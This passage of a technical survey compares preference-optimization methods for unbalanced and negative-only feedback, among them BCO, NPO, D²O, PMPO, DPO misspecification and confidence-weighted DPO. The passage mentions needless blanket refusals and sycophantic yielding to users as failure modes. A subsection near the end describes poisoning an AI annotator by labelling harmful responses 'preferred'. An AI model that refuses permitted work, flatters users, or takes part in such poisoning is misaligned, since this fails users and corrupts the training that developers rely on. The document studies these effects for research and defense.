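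where $\mathcal{D}^+$ holds the desirable examples and $\mathcal{D}^-$ the undesirable ones. The loss trains the model as a classifier that should give desirable responses an implicit reward above the reference point $\delta$ and undesirable responses one below it. Since the formula averages each class separately, the larger class does not automatically have more influence.

BCO has a close connection to DPO. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

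$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}} \;<\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}} = \sigma(a+b)$$

Let $a$ be the desirable response's distance above $\delta$ and $b$ the undesirable response's distance below it. Their sum is the margin that the two responses would have as a pair, whatever the value of $\delta$. The BCO loss on the two responses is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it forces the DPO loss down as well. The gap between them depends on $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$, which is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are equal. The best reference point is therefore halfway between the two implicit rewards, and BCO uses the corresponding midpoint for the two classes:

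$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

BCO's reference point, $\delta$, can be negative, whereas KTO's cannot go below zero. Suppose training has lowered the probability of every response, so that desirable examples have an implicit reward of −1 and undesirable ones −5. Both rewards are then below KTO's reference point, but BCO's is −3, which still separates the good examples from the bad. However, BCO's loss then does little to raise the desirable responses back to their original probabilities.

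### How the reference point drifts

Ma and colleagues report that standard BCO estimates $\delta$ by averaging all the rewards in a batch together. When one class is larger, this estimate shifts towards that class's average reward. A midpoint between the two class averages would not shift this way, because it does not depend on the size of the classes.

A batch might contain one desirable example with an implicit reward of 1 and ten undesirable examples with implicit rewards of −1 each. The midpoint between the classes would be 0, but the average of all eleven rewards would be −0.82. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes on each class in this case.

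| Reference point | Push on the desirable class | Push on the undesirable class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| −0.82 (joint average) | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The drift makes the desirable example look well learned and the undesirable examples look barely learned. Training then pushes against the undesirable class more than three times as hard as it pushes toward the desirable class, although the formula gives the classes equal weight. Reweighting by class size does not remove this error, because it comes from the reference point.

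Ma and colleagues correct it by keeping a separate running average of the rewards in each class and setting the reference point $\delta$ to the midpoint between the two averages. Each batch updates the averages only slightly, with recent batches counting most, so a batch with few or no desirable examples no longer moves $\delta$ far.

Their application is personalization, where a model learns to write like one particular user. The user's texts are the desirable examples, and other people's texts are the undesirable ones. Since other people's texts are plentiful, the classes are naturally unequal. Ma and colleagues compared ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 texts by others for every text by the user. With the joint average, performance dropped as the ratio moved away from 1. At 1.5, with little data from the user, the method performed worse than supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts alone. Separate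 running averages made it much less sensitive to the ratio.

The correction did not make up for a shortage of desirable examples. When less than half of the user's history was available, a ratio of 1.5 did worse than equal numbers, even with the correction. Once there was enough history, having more of other people's texts helped, and the joint average also worked reasonably well. These ratios are mild, so the test does not show whether the correction would work at one to ten or one to a hundred.

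Another user's text, though labeled undesirable, shares much of what makes the target user's text a good product review or headline. Ma and colleagues estimate how much the two groups overlap and subtract a matching share of the penalty. Their main comparison used equal numbers from each group. Measured by shared words, ordinary BCO and KTO both matched the user's real texts less well than supervised fine-tuning did. The version with the overlap correction did better on all five writing tasks. An undesirable label that only means "not this user" can evidently do harm even when the classes are balanced.

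### Many rejected responses for one chosen response

Good responses often cost far more to collect than bad ones. A developer might have only one expert answer per prompt but be able to sample dozens of weaker ones from a model. Self-Contrast, a method published in 2024, takes advantage of this by starting from supervised fine-tuning data, which has one good response per prompt. The fine-tuned model generates many more responses, and a separate model measures how similar each is to the good one. Self-Contrast discards the most similar responses and uses the rest as rejected responses in DPO. In experiments on three datasets, it outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO, and its performance kept improving as the number of rejected responses grew.

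Pairing one chosen response with many rejected ones in DPO has a different effect from adding undesirable examples to KTO. Each DPO pair pushes the chosen response up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, so a chosen response that appears in 16 pairs is pushed up 16 times. DPO therefore balances the two automatically, while KTO needs $\lambda_D$ to do so. Discarding the rejected responses most similar to the chosen one may also reduce likelihood displacement, although a response that differs from the expert's answer can still be good.

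The benefit of more rejected responses has a limit. Suppose the gradients of individual chosen and rejected responses vary independently around their averages, each with a variance of 1. With one chosen response and $n$ rejected ones per prompt, the variance of the averaged update is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

This value is 2 with one rejected response, 1.25 with four and 1.06 with sixteen. It never falls below 1, because the single chosen response always contributes 1. With four chosen and four rejected responses, it would be 0.5. Self-Contrast argues that many rejected responses can approximate a more balanced dataset. The calculation only partly supports this, because adding rejected responses does not reduce the noise from the chosen response.

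Guo and colleagues later compared using two and four responses per prompt, with UltraFeedback's scores instead of binary labels. For the two-response version, they kept the best response and a randomly chosen one of the others. They trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with PRO and with NCA, the loss used in the SAGE experiments described earlier.

| Benchmark | NCA, two responses | NCA, four responses | PRO, two responses | PRO, four responses |
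|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 59.39 | 59.61 | 59.47 | 59.47 |
| IFEval | 27.73 | 28.96 | 29.31 | 29.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.45 | 45.78 | 45.90 | 49.45 |
| GPQA | 31.70 | 32.14 | 30.80 | 32.81 |

The additional responses never lowered a benchmark score, and they helped most on TruthfulQA. But not all of them acted as rejected responses, because PRO compares each response's score with the average. If four responses score 9, 7, 4 and 4, the average is 6, so training favours the second-best response as well as the best. Some prompts therefore gained another good example along with the bad ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

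## Training on rejected responses alone

The most extreme experiment in the previous section kept 1% of the desirable examples, but some methods use none. These methods suit developers who can recognize bad responses but have no good ones, or who distrust the chosen responses in their data, as with PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Gradient ascent and collapse

The simplest approach is to minimize the average log-probability of the undesirable examples, $\mathcal{D}^-$:

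$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Minimizing the log-probability of rejected responses is gradient ascent on the usual training loss. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this objective has no minimum at which training could stop. The objective also depends only on the rejected response, so a model that moves the lost probability to a good answer scores the same as one that moves it to random tokens.

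In the earlier four-response example, A to D start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Five steps of size 1 against D raise A's probability to 0.98 and lower D's to about 0.00001, although no label marked A as good. The amount subtracted from D's logit grows slightly as D's probability falls, from 0.95 in the first step to almost exactly 1 in the fifth.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in machine unlearning in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and tried to make a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned about all the authors forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. In the 1% task, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply.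 Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right moment varies from task to task.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, NPO, is the DPO loss without the chosen response's term, multiplied by a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

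Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 once the probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and 0.09 after a fall by a factor of $e^{30}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

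*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound. This is consistent with the fading weight, because a loss that keeps falling towards a bound has to flatten out. But NPO approaches the bound only as the bad response's probability approaches zero, so training slows down without reaching a natural end. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

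The fading weight does not determine which responses should gain probability. In the TOFU experiments, a second loss, the retain loss, often did this through ordinary supervised training on data about the authors that the model should remember. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by testing whether the model's behaviour differed detectably from that of a model trained without the forgotten authors. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although this only means that the test found no clear difference.

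On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, only NPO with the retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and general ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained examples preserve fluent sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. Larger tasks needed a higher retain weight. NPO with the retain loss also passed when forgetting 50% of the authors, with a weight of 5, and 90%, with a weight of 12.

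Unlearning is also easier than alignment in one respect, because wrong answers can count as success. After training with NPO and the retain loss, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, which is acceptable for unlearning. Replacing one bad answer with another does not make a model better aligned.

### Contrasting bad responses with the model's own samples

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, keep the human-rejected responses, discard the chosen ones and use the model's own samples in their place. Their method is called Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O). For each rejected response $y_l$, it takes $K$ sampled responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to the same prompt:

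$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D^2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\bar s-\alpha\, s_l)\big]$$

Here $s_l$ is the log-ratio of the rejected response, $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{+}(y_l\mid x)$, and $\bar s$ is the average log-ratio of the $K$ samples against a second reference model, $\pi_{-}$. The two reference models can differ, with $\pi_{-}$ the more harmful and $\pi_{+}$ the more helpful. The main experiments used the original model for both, with $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ and $K=11$.

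The derivation extends DPO's implicit reward from single responses to distributions by averaging it over the responses drawn from each distribution. Duan and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model to compare the language model's distribution with the distribution of rejected responses. As in DPO, the term $Z(x)$ cancels. Sampling $K$ responses from the language model approximates its average reward.

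With equal $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a single reference model, D²O differs from DPO on the same $K$ pairs only in how it weights them. If two samples have margins of 3 and −3 against the rejected response, DPO gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95. It therefore strongly raises the probability of the second sample, which the model has become less likely to generate, even if that sample is harmful. D²O averages the margins first and gives both samples a weight of 0.5.

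Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's. Ties did not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean a model got worse.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
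|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on the original pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D²O without samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D²O, samples without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| DPO with the same samples as D²O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Without the samples, D²O is essentially the NPO loss. That version did about as well as DPO on the original pairs, so the human-chosen responses added little in this dataset.

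The full method's advantage depends on the instructions the model received when it wrote its samples. For most samples, Duan and colleagues added one of 11 moral instructions to the prompt, such as a request to avoid harmful content. They removed the instruction for training, so the model learned to answer as if it had received one. When the model wrote its samples without these instructions, the trained model was almost as harmful as the original Alpaca, and much more harmful than a model trained without samples.

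Samples generated without instructions come from a distribution close to the reference model's, so their average log-ratio is highest when training leaves the model unchanged (by the identity in the discussion of likelihood displacement). These samples therefore keep the model close to its original, harmful behaviour, whereas instructed samples move it towards safer answers.

Most of D²O's sampling can happen before training. When all of it did, harmfulness was −4.21 and the win rate was 61.8%, so the method works offline.

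### A negative term that needs a KL penalty

A KL penalty also appears in PMPO, where it follows from the derivation. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from the aim of maximizing the probability of a good outcome. Let $b(y\mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ is bad, and let $Z$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. Keeping only the good outcomes gives the target

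$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1-b(y\mid x)\big)}{1-Z}$$

The usual way to fit a model to this target is to maximize the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over $q$. Expanding $1-b$ splits that average into two parts. The 1 gives an average over all of the reference model's responses, which equals a negative KL divergence plus a constant. The $-b$ gives a term that lowers the bad responses. After rescaling, the objective to maximize is

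$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

with $\beta = 1/Z$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace this prompt-dependent value with a constant that developers tune. When desirable examples are available, PMPO adds their log-likelihood with weight $\alpha$ and gives the negative term weight $1-\alpha$.

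In the four-response example, if D is the only bad response, $Z$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ should be 20. The best model then gives D no probability and raises A, B and C in proportion, to 0.632, 0.263 and 0.105. With $\beta = 40$, D keeps a probability of 0.026. With any $\beta$ below 20, the objective has no maximum, because the gain from pushing D towards zero outweighs the penalty. A large enough penalty therefore fixes both faults of gradient ascent, because it gives the objective a maximum and determines how the probability taken from D is redistributed.

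The experiments broadly agree with this. On simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues sampled four actions at a time and labelled the worst two bad. Half the samples were therefore bad, so $1/Z$ was 2, and they used this value when training on bad actions alone. That training reached good performance, but only with $\beta$ above about 1, and performance could quickly collapse without the penalty. Training on good actions alone was insensitive to $\beta$.

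Their language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four new responses per prompt and labelled the bottom two bad. Training on the bad responses alone raised the reward when $\beta$ was above 1, but training on both good and bad responses raised it faster. The training was on-policy because the model kept generating new responses.

An offline test used a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. The researchers trained a value function on all 140,000 recorded episodes and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitation of all the episodes served as the KL penalty.

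| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Good actions | 27 |
| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| Good and bad actions and imitation | 93 |

Bad labels more than tripled the reward from imitation, while good labels barely changed it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The labelled episodes contained few good actions, and imitating the full dataset supplied many more.

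The result may not extend to preference datasets with responses from other models, because PMPO's derivation assumes that the bad examples come from the reference model. If the only bad example for a prompt has a reference probability of one in a thousand, $\beta$ would have to be at least 1,000 for the objective to have a maximum. Long responses are usually far less likely than that. Training on a fixed dataset of unlikely bad responses with an ordinary $\beta$ could therefore bring back the original problem, although early stopping may hide it.

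### Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics

The strongest result for negative feedback comes from on-policy reinforcement learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight new answers to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. One version trained only on the right answers and another only on the wrong ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH and AIME 2025 benchmarks. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

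| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone performed nearly as well as PPO and GRPO when the model had one attempt per problem, and it kept the model's answers varied over many attempts. Training on right answers alone narrowed the model's output toward the solutions it had sampled. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, given that the test has 30 problems and each counts for 3.3 points.

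Penalizing wrong answers is less one-sided here than it sounds. Every answer is either right or wrong, so

$$\sum_{y\ \mathrm{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1-\sum_{y\ \mathrm{right}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Lowering the probability of wrong answers and raising the probability of right ones are the same objective when averaged over all possible answers. They can differ only because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and because of details such as how it averages and limits updates. Training on a right answer takes probability from all the others, including other correct ones, while training on a wrong answer raises the others' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues argue that updating on wrong answers this way preserves what the model already knows.

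The finding may not carry over to a fixed dataset, largely because on-policy training penalizes a wrong answer only as often as the model writes it. If an answer's probability falls to one in a million, a model that samples eight answers per visit to the problem will write it about once every 125,000 visits. Training on a fixed dataset penalizes the same answer in every epoch, long after the model has stopped writing it, and pushing down unlikely responses causes squeezing. A fixed set of bad responses also gives no information about the responses outside it, whereas the program checks every answer the model samples.

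The starting model matters too. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so making wrong answers less likely could make correct ones more likely. Training on wrong answers alone also brought Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off, to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt per problem. It scored 94.5% with thinking on, so this training also drew on an existing ability. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models. They report that performance declined after hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone, and that including right answers at a tenth of the usual weight avoided the decline.

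### The Via Negativa argument

In March 2026, Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, used several of these methods to argue that prohibitions are inherently better training signals than preferences. The paper reports no new experiments. Its argument has five premises:

1. What counts as a better response depends on the context and on many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify it.
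2. Models trained on comparisons therefore learn superficial correlates of quality, such as agreeing with the user.
3. Prohibitions are discrete, independent, checkable and stable across contexts, so people could in principle list them all.
4. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores any. After enough of them, nearly everything left is acceptable.
5. Methods that use only negative feedback already match fuller ones.

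Cheng concludes that alignment research should focus on learning what people reject. Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim that no number of confirmations can prove. But rejecting a response does not identify a good one, just as refuting a theory does not show which other theory is true.

The first premise is plausible, but it applies to rejected responses as well. In a comparison, judging one answer worse takes the same context as judging the other better. The problem of superficial correlates also affects rejected responses. In the Olmo 3 experiments described earlier, the rejected responses accounted for much of the increase in the model's tendency to give in to users' objections.

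### Whether prohibitions are finite

Cheng's examples of prohibitions include factual errors, malware, private information and contradictions. There are too many possible errors to list individually. A model asked for a country's capital, for example, could name thousands of wrong places. A rule against false statements covers them all, but a rule in favour of helpful answers is just as short, and the difficulty with both is applying them.

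Whether a prohibition applies can also depend on context. A sentence that would be a factual error in an encyclopedia may be fine in a novel, and code that would be dangerous in a stranger's hands may be a normal exercise in a security course. The premise holds best for faults that are easy to check, such as a wrong final answer in mathematics or a broken format.

### Whether the cited methods use only negative information

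The methods that Cheng cites in support of the fifth premise mostly use positive information too. NPO worked best with the retain loss. D²O learned from answers written under moral instructions, which Duan and colleagues call positive instances. In the mathematics experiments, the program needed the correct answer to identify wrong ones.

Cheng also cites KTO, which trains on desirable examples. KTO's recommended weights give these examples at least as much influence as undesirable ones. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, has a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then uses the rewritten answers as examples to imitate.

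The clearest support for Cheng's claim is that the version of D²O without samples matched DPO on the original pairs. But even that version's loss compares the model being trained with a frozen copy that could already answer prompts.

### Avoiding every fault and still being useless

Adding a prohibition cannot enlarge the set of permitted responses, but the responses that remain may still be bad. A model could answer every question with "I can't help with that" without breaking rules against malware, invented citations, private data or contradicting established facts. A further rule could forbid needless refusals. But to decide which refusals are needless, someone has to judge what the user needs, which brings back the context-dependence of the first premise.

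Training shifts probability among responses, whereas the fourth premise assumes that it deletes them one by one. In the refusal experiments described earlier, lowering the probability of some refusals made harmful answers more likely.

In a test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Duan and colleagues added high-quality answers selected with GPT-4o as positive examples. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed, moving from −15.13 to −15.35.

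Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal fits the evidence better than the wider theory. To test the wider theory, Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers and agree less often with false claims. But that pattern could also arise if annotators preferred concise and accurate answers. A more direct test would train two copies of one model on equal numbers of labels from the same annotators, using prohibitions for one and comparisons for the other.

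## Datasets that over-represent some topics, people or kinds of pair

The proportions of topics in a preference dataset matter when the model cannot satisfy all the comparisons at once, either because it is not flexible enough or because the people who made the comparisons disagree. A dataset with nine pairs about coding for every pair about medicine need not make the model worse at medicine, because a flexible enough model could learn both sets of preferences.

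### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times the dataset compares responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. With the label noise averaged out, the implicit reward that minimizes the DPO loss is

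$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$, and $p_r$ is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives under the reward $r$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every implicit reward that the language model can produce by changing its weights. DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, meaning that it finds the closest reward in the set, with errors on frequent comparisons counting for more. This follows because the expected loss on a comparison is this KL divergence plus the entropy of the labellers' choices, which training cannot change.

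If some reward in $\mathcal{R}$ matches all the true reward differences, it makes every term in the sum zero. Multiplying any count by a hundred then doesn't change the solution, provided the dataset links the responses through enough comparisons to fix their differences. With a limited number of labels, rare comparisons would still give noisier estimates. Gopalan and colleagues expect an exact match to be unusual, because a language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response. Without an exact match, the counts help determine which comparisons the model gets right.

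### One parameter and three responses

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

No value of $\theta$ fits all three comparisons, because C always lies between A and B in implicit reward, although it is the worst response. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by $\theta$ and that of B by $2\theta$, while that of B exceeds that of C by $-\theta$. The true differences are 1, −1 and 2. Fitting the comparison between A and C therefore requires a positive $\theta$, while the other two require a negative one. The DPO loss is lowest where these demands balance:

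$$n_{AC}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big] + 2n_{AB}\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big] + n_{BC}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-\theta)\big] = 0$$

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | $\theta$ after DPO | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

When most comparisons are between responses A and C, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward, even though the labels contain no systematic errors and the optimizer finds the exact minimum. The failure therefore differs from likelihood displacement, which researchers usually explain through individual gradient steps.

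RLHF with the correct reward would avoid the problem. With the same one-parameter model and $\beta = 1$, it would set $\theta$ to about −1 whatever the counts, for an average reward of 1.42. But developers fit reward models to the same comparisons, so a reward model that was too simple would also depend on the counts.

Equal counts do not always help. Suppose the reference model has $\theta = 2$ and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. DPO on equal counts lowers $\theta$ by the same 0.43 as before. Most of the probability that A loses now goes to C, which started out much more likely than B, and the average reward falls by about 0.03. Gopalan and colleagues argue that choosing reliable counts requires already knowing the true reward.

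In public datasets, most responses appear in only one comparison, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. A developer can still observe how often similar comparisons occur, such as pairs where a cautious response was preferred to a detailed one. The model fits all these pairs with the same weights, so a common kind of pair can have much the same effect as a repeated pair.

### Adding offsets to the implicit reward

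Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to each response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes that would leave the RLHF solution the same, at least for small movements away from the reference model. In the example with a uniform reference model, this means giving A and B equal offsets. With $\theta = -0.5$, an offset of 1.5 for A and B reproduces the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so AuxDPO settles at −0.5 for both sets of counts, with an average reward of 1.20. It does not reach RLHF's −1 because the derivation assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

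They also trained Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. The gain is large, but these runs did not vary how often any kind of comparison appeared, so they do not show that uneven counts had limited DPO's accuracy. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

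### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The more helpful response in a pair is not always the more harmless one. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, used a safety dataset of 83,400 pairs with separate labels for the two qualities. They kept only the roughly 55,000 pairs whose two labels matched, so the labels disagreed in about a third of the original pairs.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested different mixtures of the harmlessness and helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on human comparisons, then had it label new pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model. The small model's training data was 80%, 50% or 20% harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness comparisons making up the rest, while the larger model's pairs were always split evenly between the two.

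Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the annotator's confidence:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the annotator's scores for the response it prefers and the other one. A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. They compared it with WS-DPO, an older method that weights every pair equally and trains its annotator differently. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of its fine-tuned starting version.

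| Annotator's data, harmlessness/helpfulness | Harmlessness, CW-DPO | Harmlessness, WS-DPO | Helpfulness, CW-DPO | Helpfulness, WS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 61.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| 50/50 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| 20/80 | 56.1 | 52.2 | 67.1 | 62.4 |

Uneven data mostly shifted performance between helpfulness and harmlessness. With CW-DPO, the average of the two scores stayed between 61.1 and 62.1 and was slightly higher for the even mixture. The trade-off was worse when harmlessness data dominated. Moving from an even mixture to 80% harmlessness data raised harmlessness by 1.1 points but lowered helpfulness by 3.1.

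WS-DPO's harmlessness scores span 7.1 points and CW-DPO's span 5.5. This difference is modest, although Afzali and colleagues describe WS-DPO as much more sensitive to the mixture. They ran each configuration once. The starting model also differed between rows, because they fine-tuned it on responses the annotator had chosen. A biased annotator could therefore lower the scores of both the trained model and the baseline, which would hide some of the damage.

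The larger model's own pairs stayed balanced, so the experiment shows the effect of training the labeller on uneven data. It does not test DPO directly on an uneven set of human-labelled pairs, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

In the same work, small models seemed to have trouble learning both goals. The 0.5-billion-parameter annotator agreed with human labels on 65.3% of pairs after training on harmlessness data, 63.1% after training on helpfulness data and 63.2% after training on both. A 125-million-parameter annotator scored 69.1%, 64.2% and 63.8%. If the two goals had not interfered, each combined score should have been close to the average of the separate ones, or higher because of the extra data. The lower combined scores fit the projection theorem, although combining the sets may have made the task harder for other reasons.

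### Poisoning one topic

Afzali and colleagues also tested an attack on the annotator. They supposed that a developer wanted a helpful model, and they added a few harmlessness pairs with the harmful response labelled "preferred". They picked pairs with large gaps in reward-model scores to strengthen the attack. The poisoned annotator then labelled helpfulness pairs and some harmlessness pairs, and the larger model trained on them. The table gives the larger model's scores on harmlessness prompts.

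| Poisoning ratio | CW-DPO | WS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| 15% | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| 20% | 65.1 | 62.2 |

CW-DPO lost 4.2 points between the lowest and highest ratios, and WS-DPO lost 7.9. Even at a ratio of 5%, every harmlessness pair given to the annotator had the wrong label, so a developer who checked only the error rate of the whole dataset could miss how concentrated the errors were. Confidence weighting gives limited protection, because an annotator can assign high confidence to something it has learned wrongly.

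### One group with ten times the data

Even a perfectly flexible model cannot satisfy everyone if people disagree. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study what a single reward model learns when users have different goals but share some safety rules. The preferences are between trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

Suppose the dataset covers every pair from a set of $T$ trajectories, and one group supplies a share $p$ of the comparisons. A reward fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks trajectories by how many comparisons they win. If the group places one trajectory above another with $N$ others in between, the higher one gets a lead of $N+1$ wins from that group. Everyone else can give the lower one a lead of at most $T-1$. The group's order is therefore sure to prevail if $p(N+1) > (1-p)(T-1)$, which rearranges to

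$$p > \frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

Lin and Brown prove that the learned reward copies the group's whole ranking if this holds for the smallest $N$ among the pairs on which users disagree. The threshold is never below one half, and it approaches 1 when users disagree about trajectories that the group ranks close together. With 100 trajectories and a group that contributes ten times as much data as everyone else, the guarantee applies if at least nine other trajectories lie between the two in each disputed pair. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the reward may also copy the ranking of a smaller majority.

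If every user penalizes unsafe behaviour heavily enough, they all rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that the learned reward preserves this shared rule, however unevenly groups of users contribute to the data.

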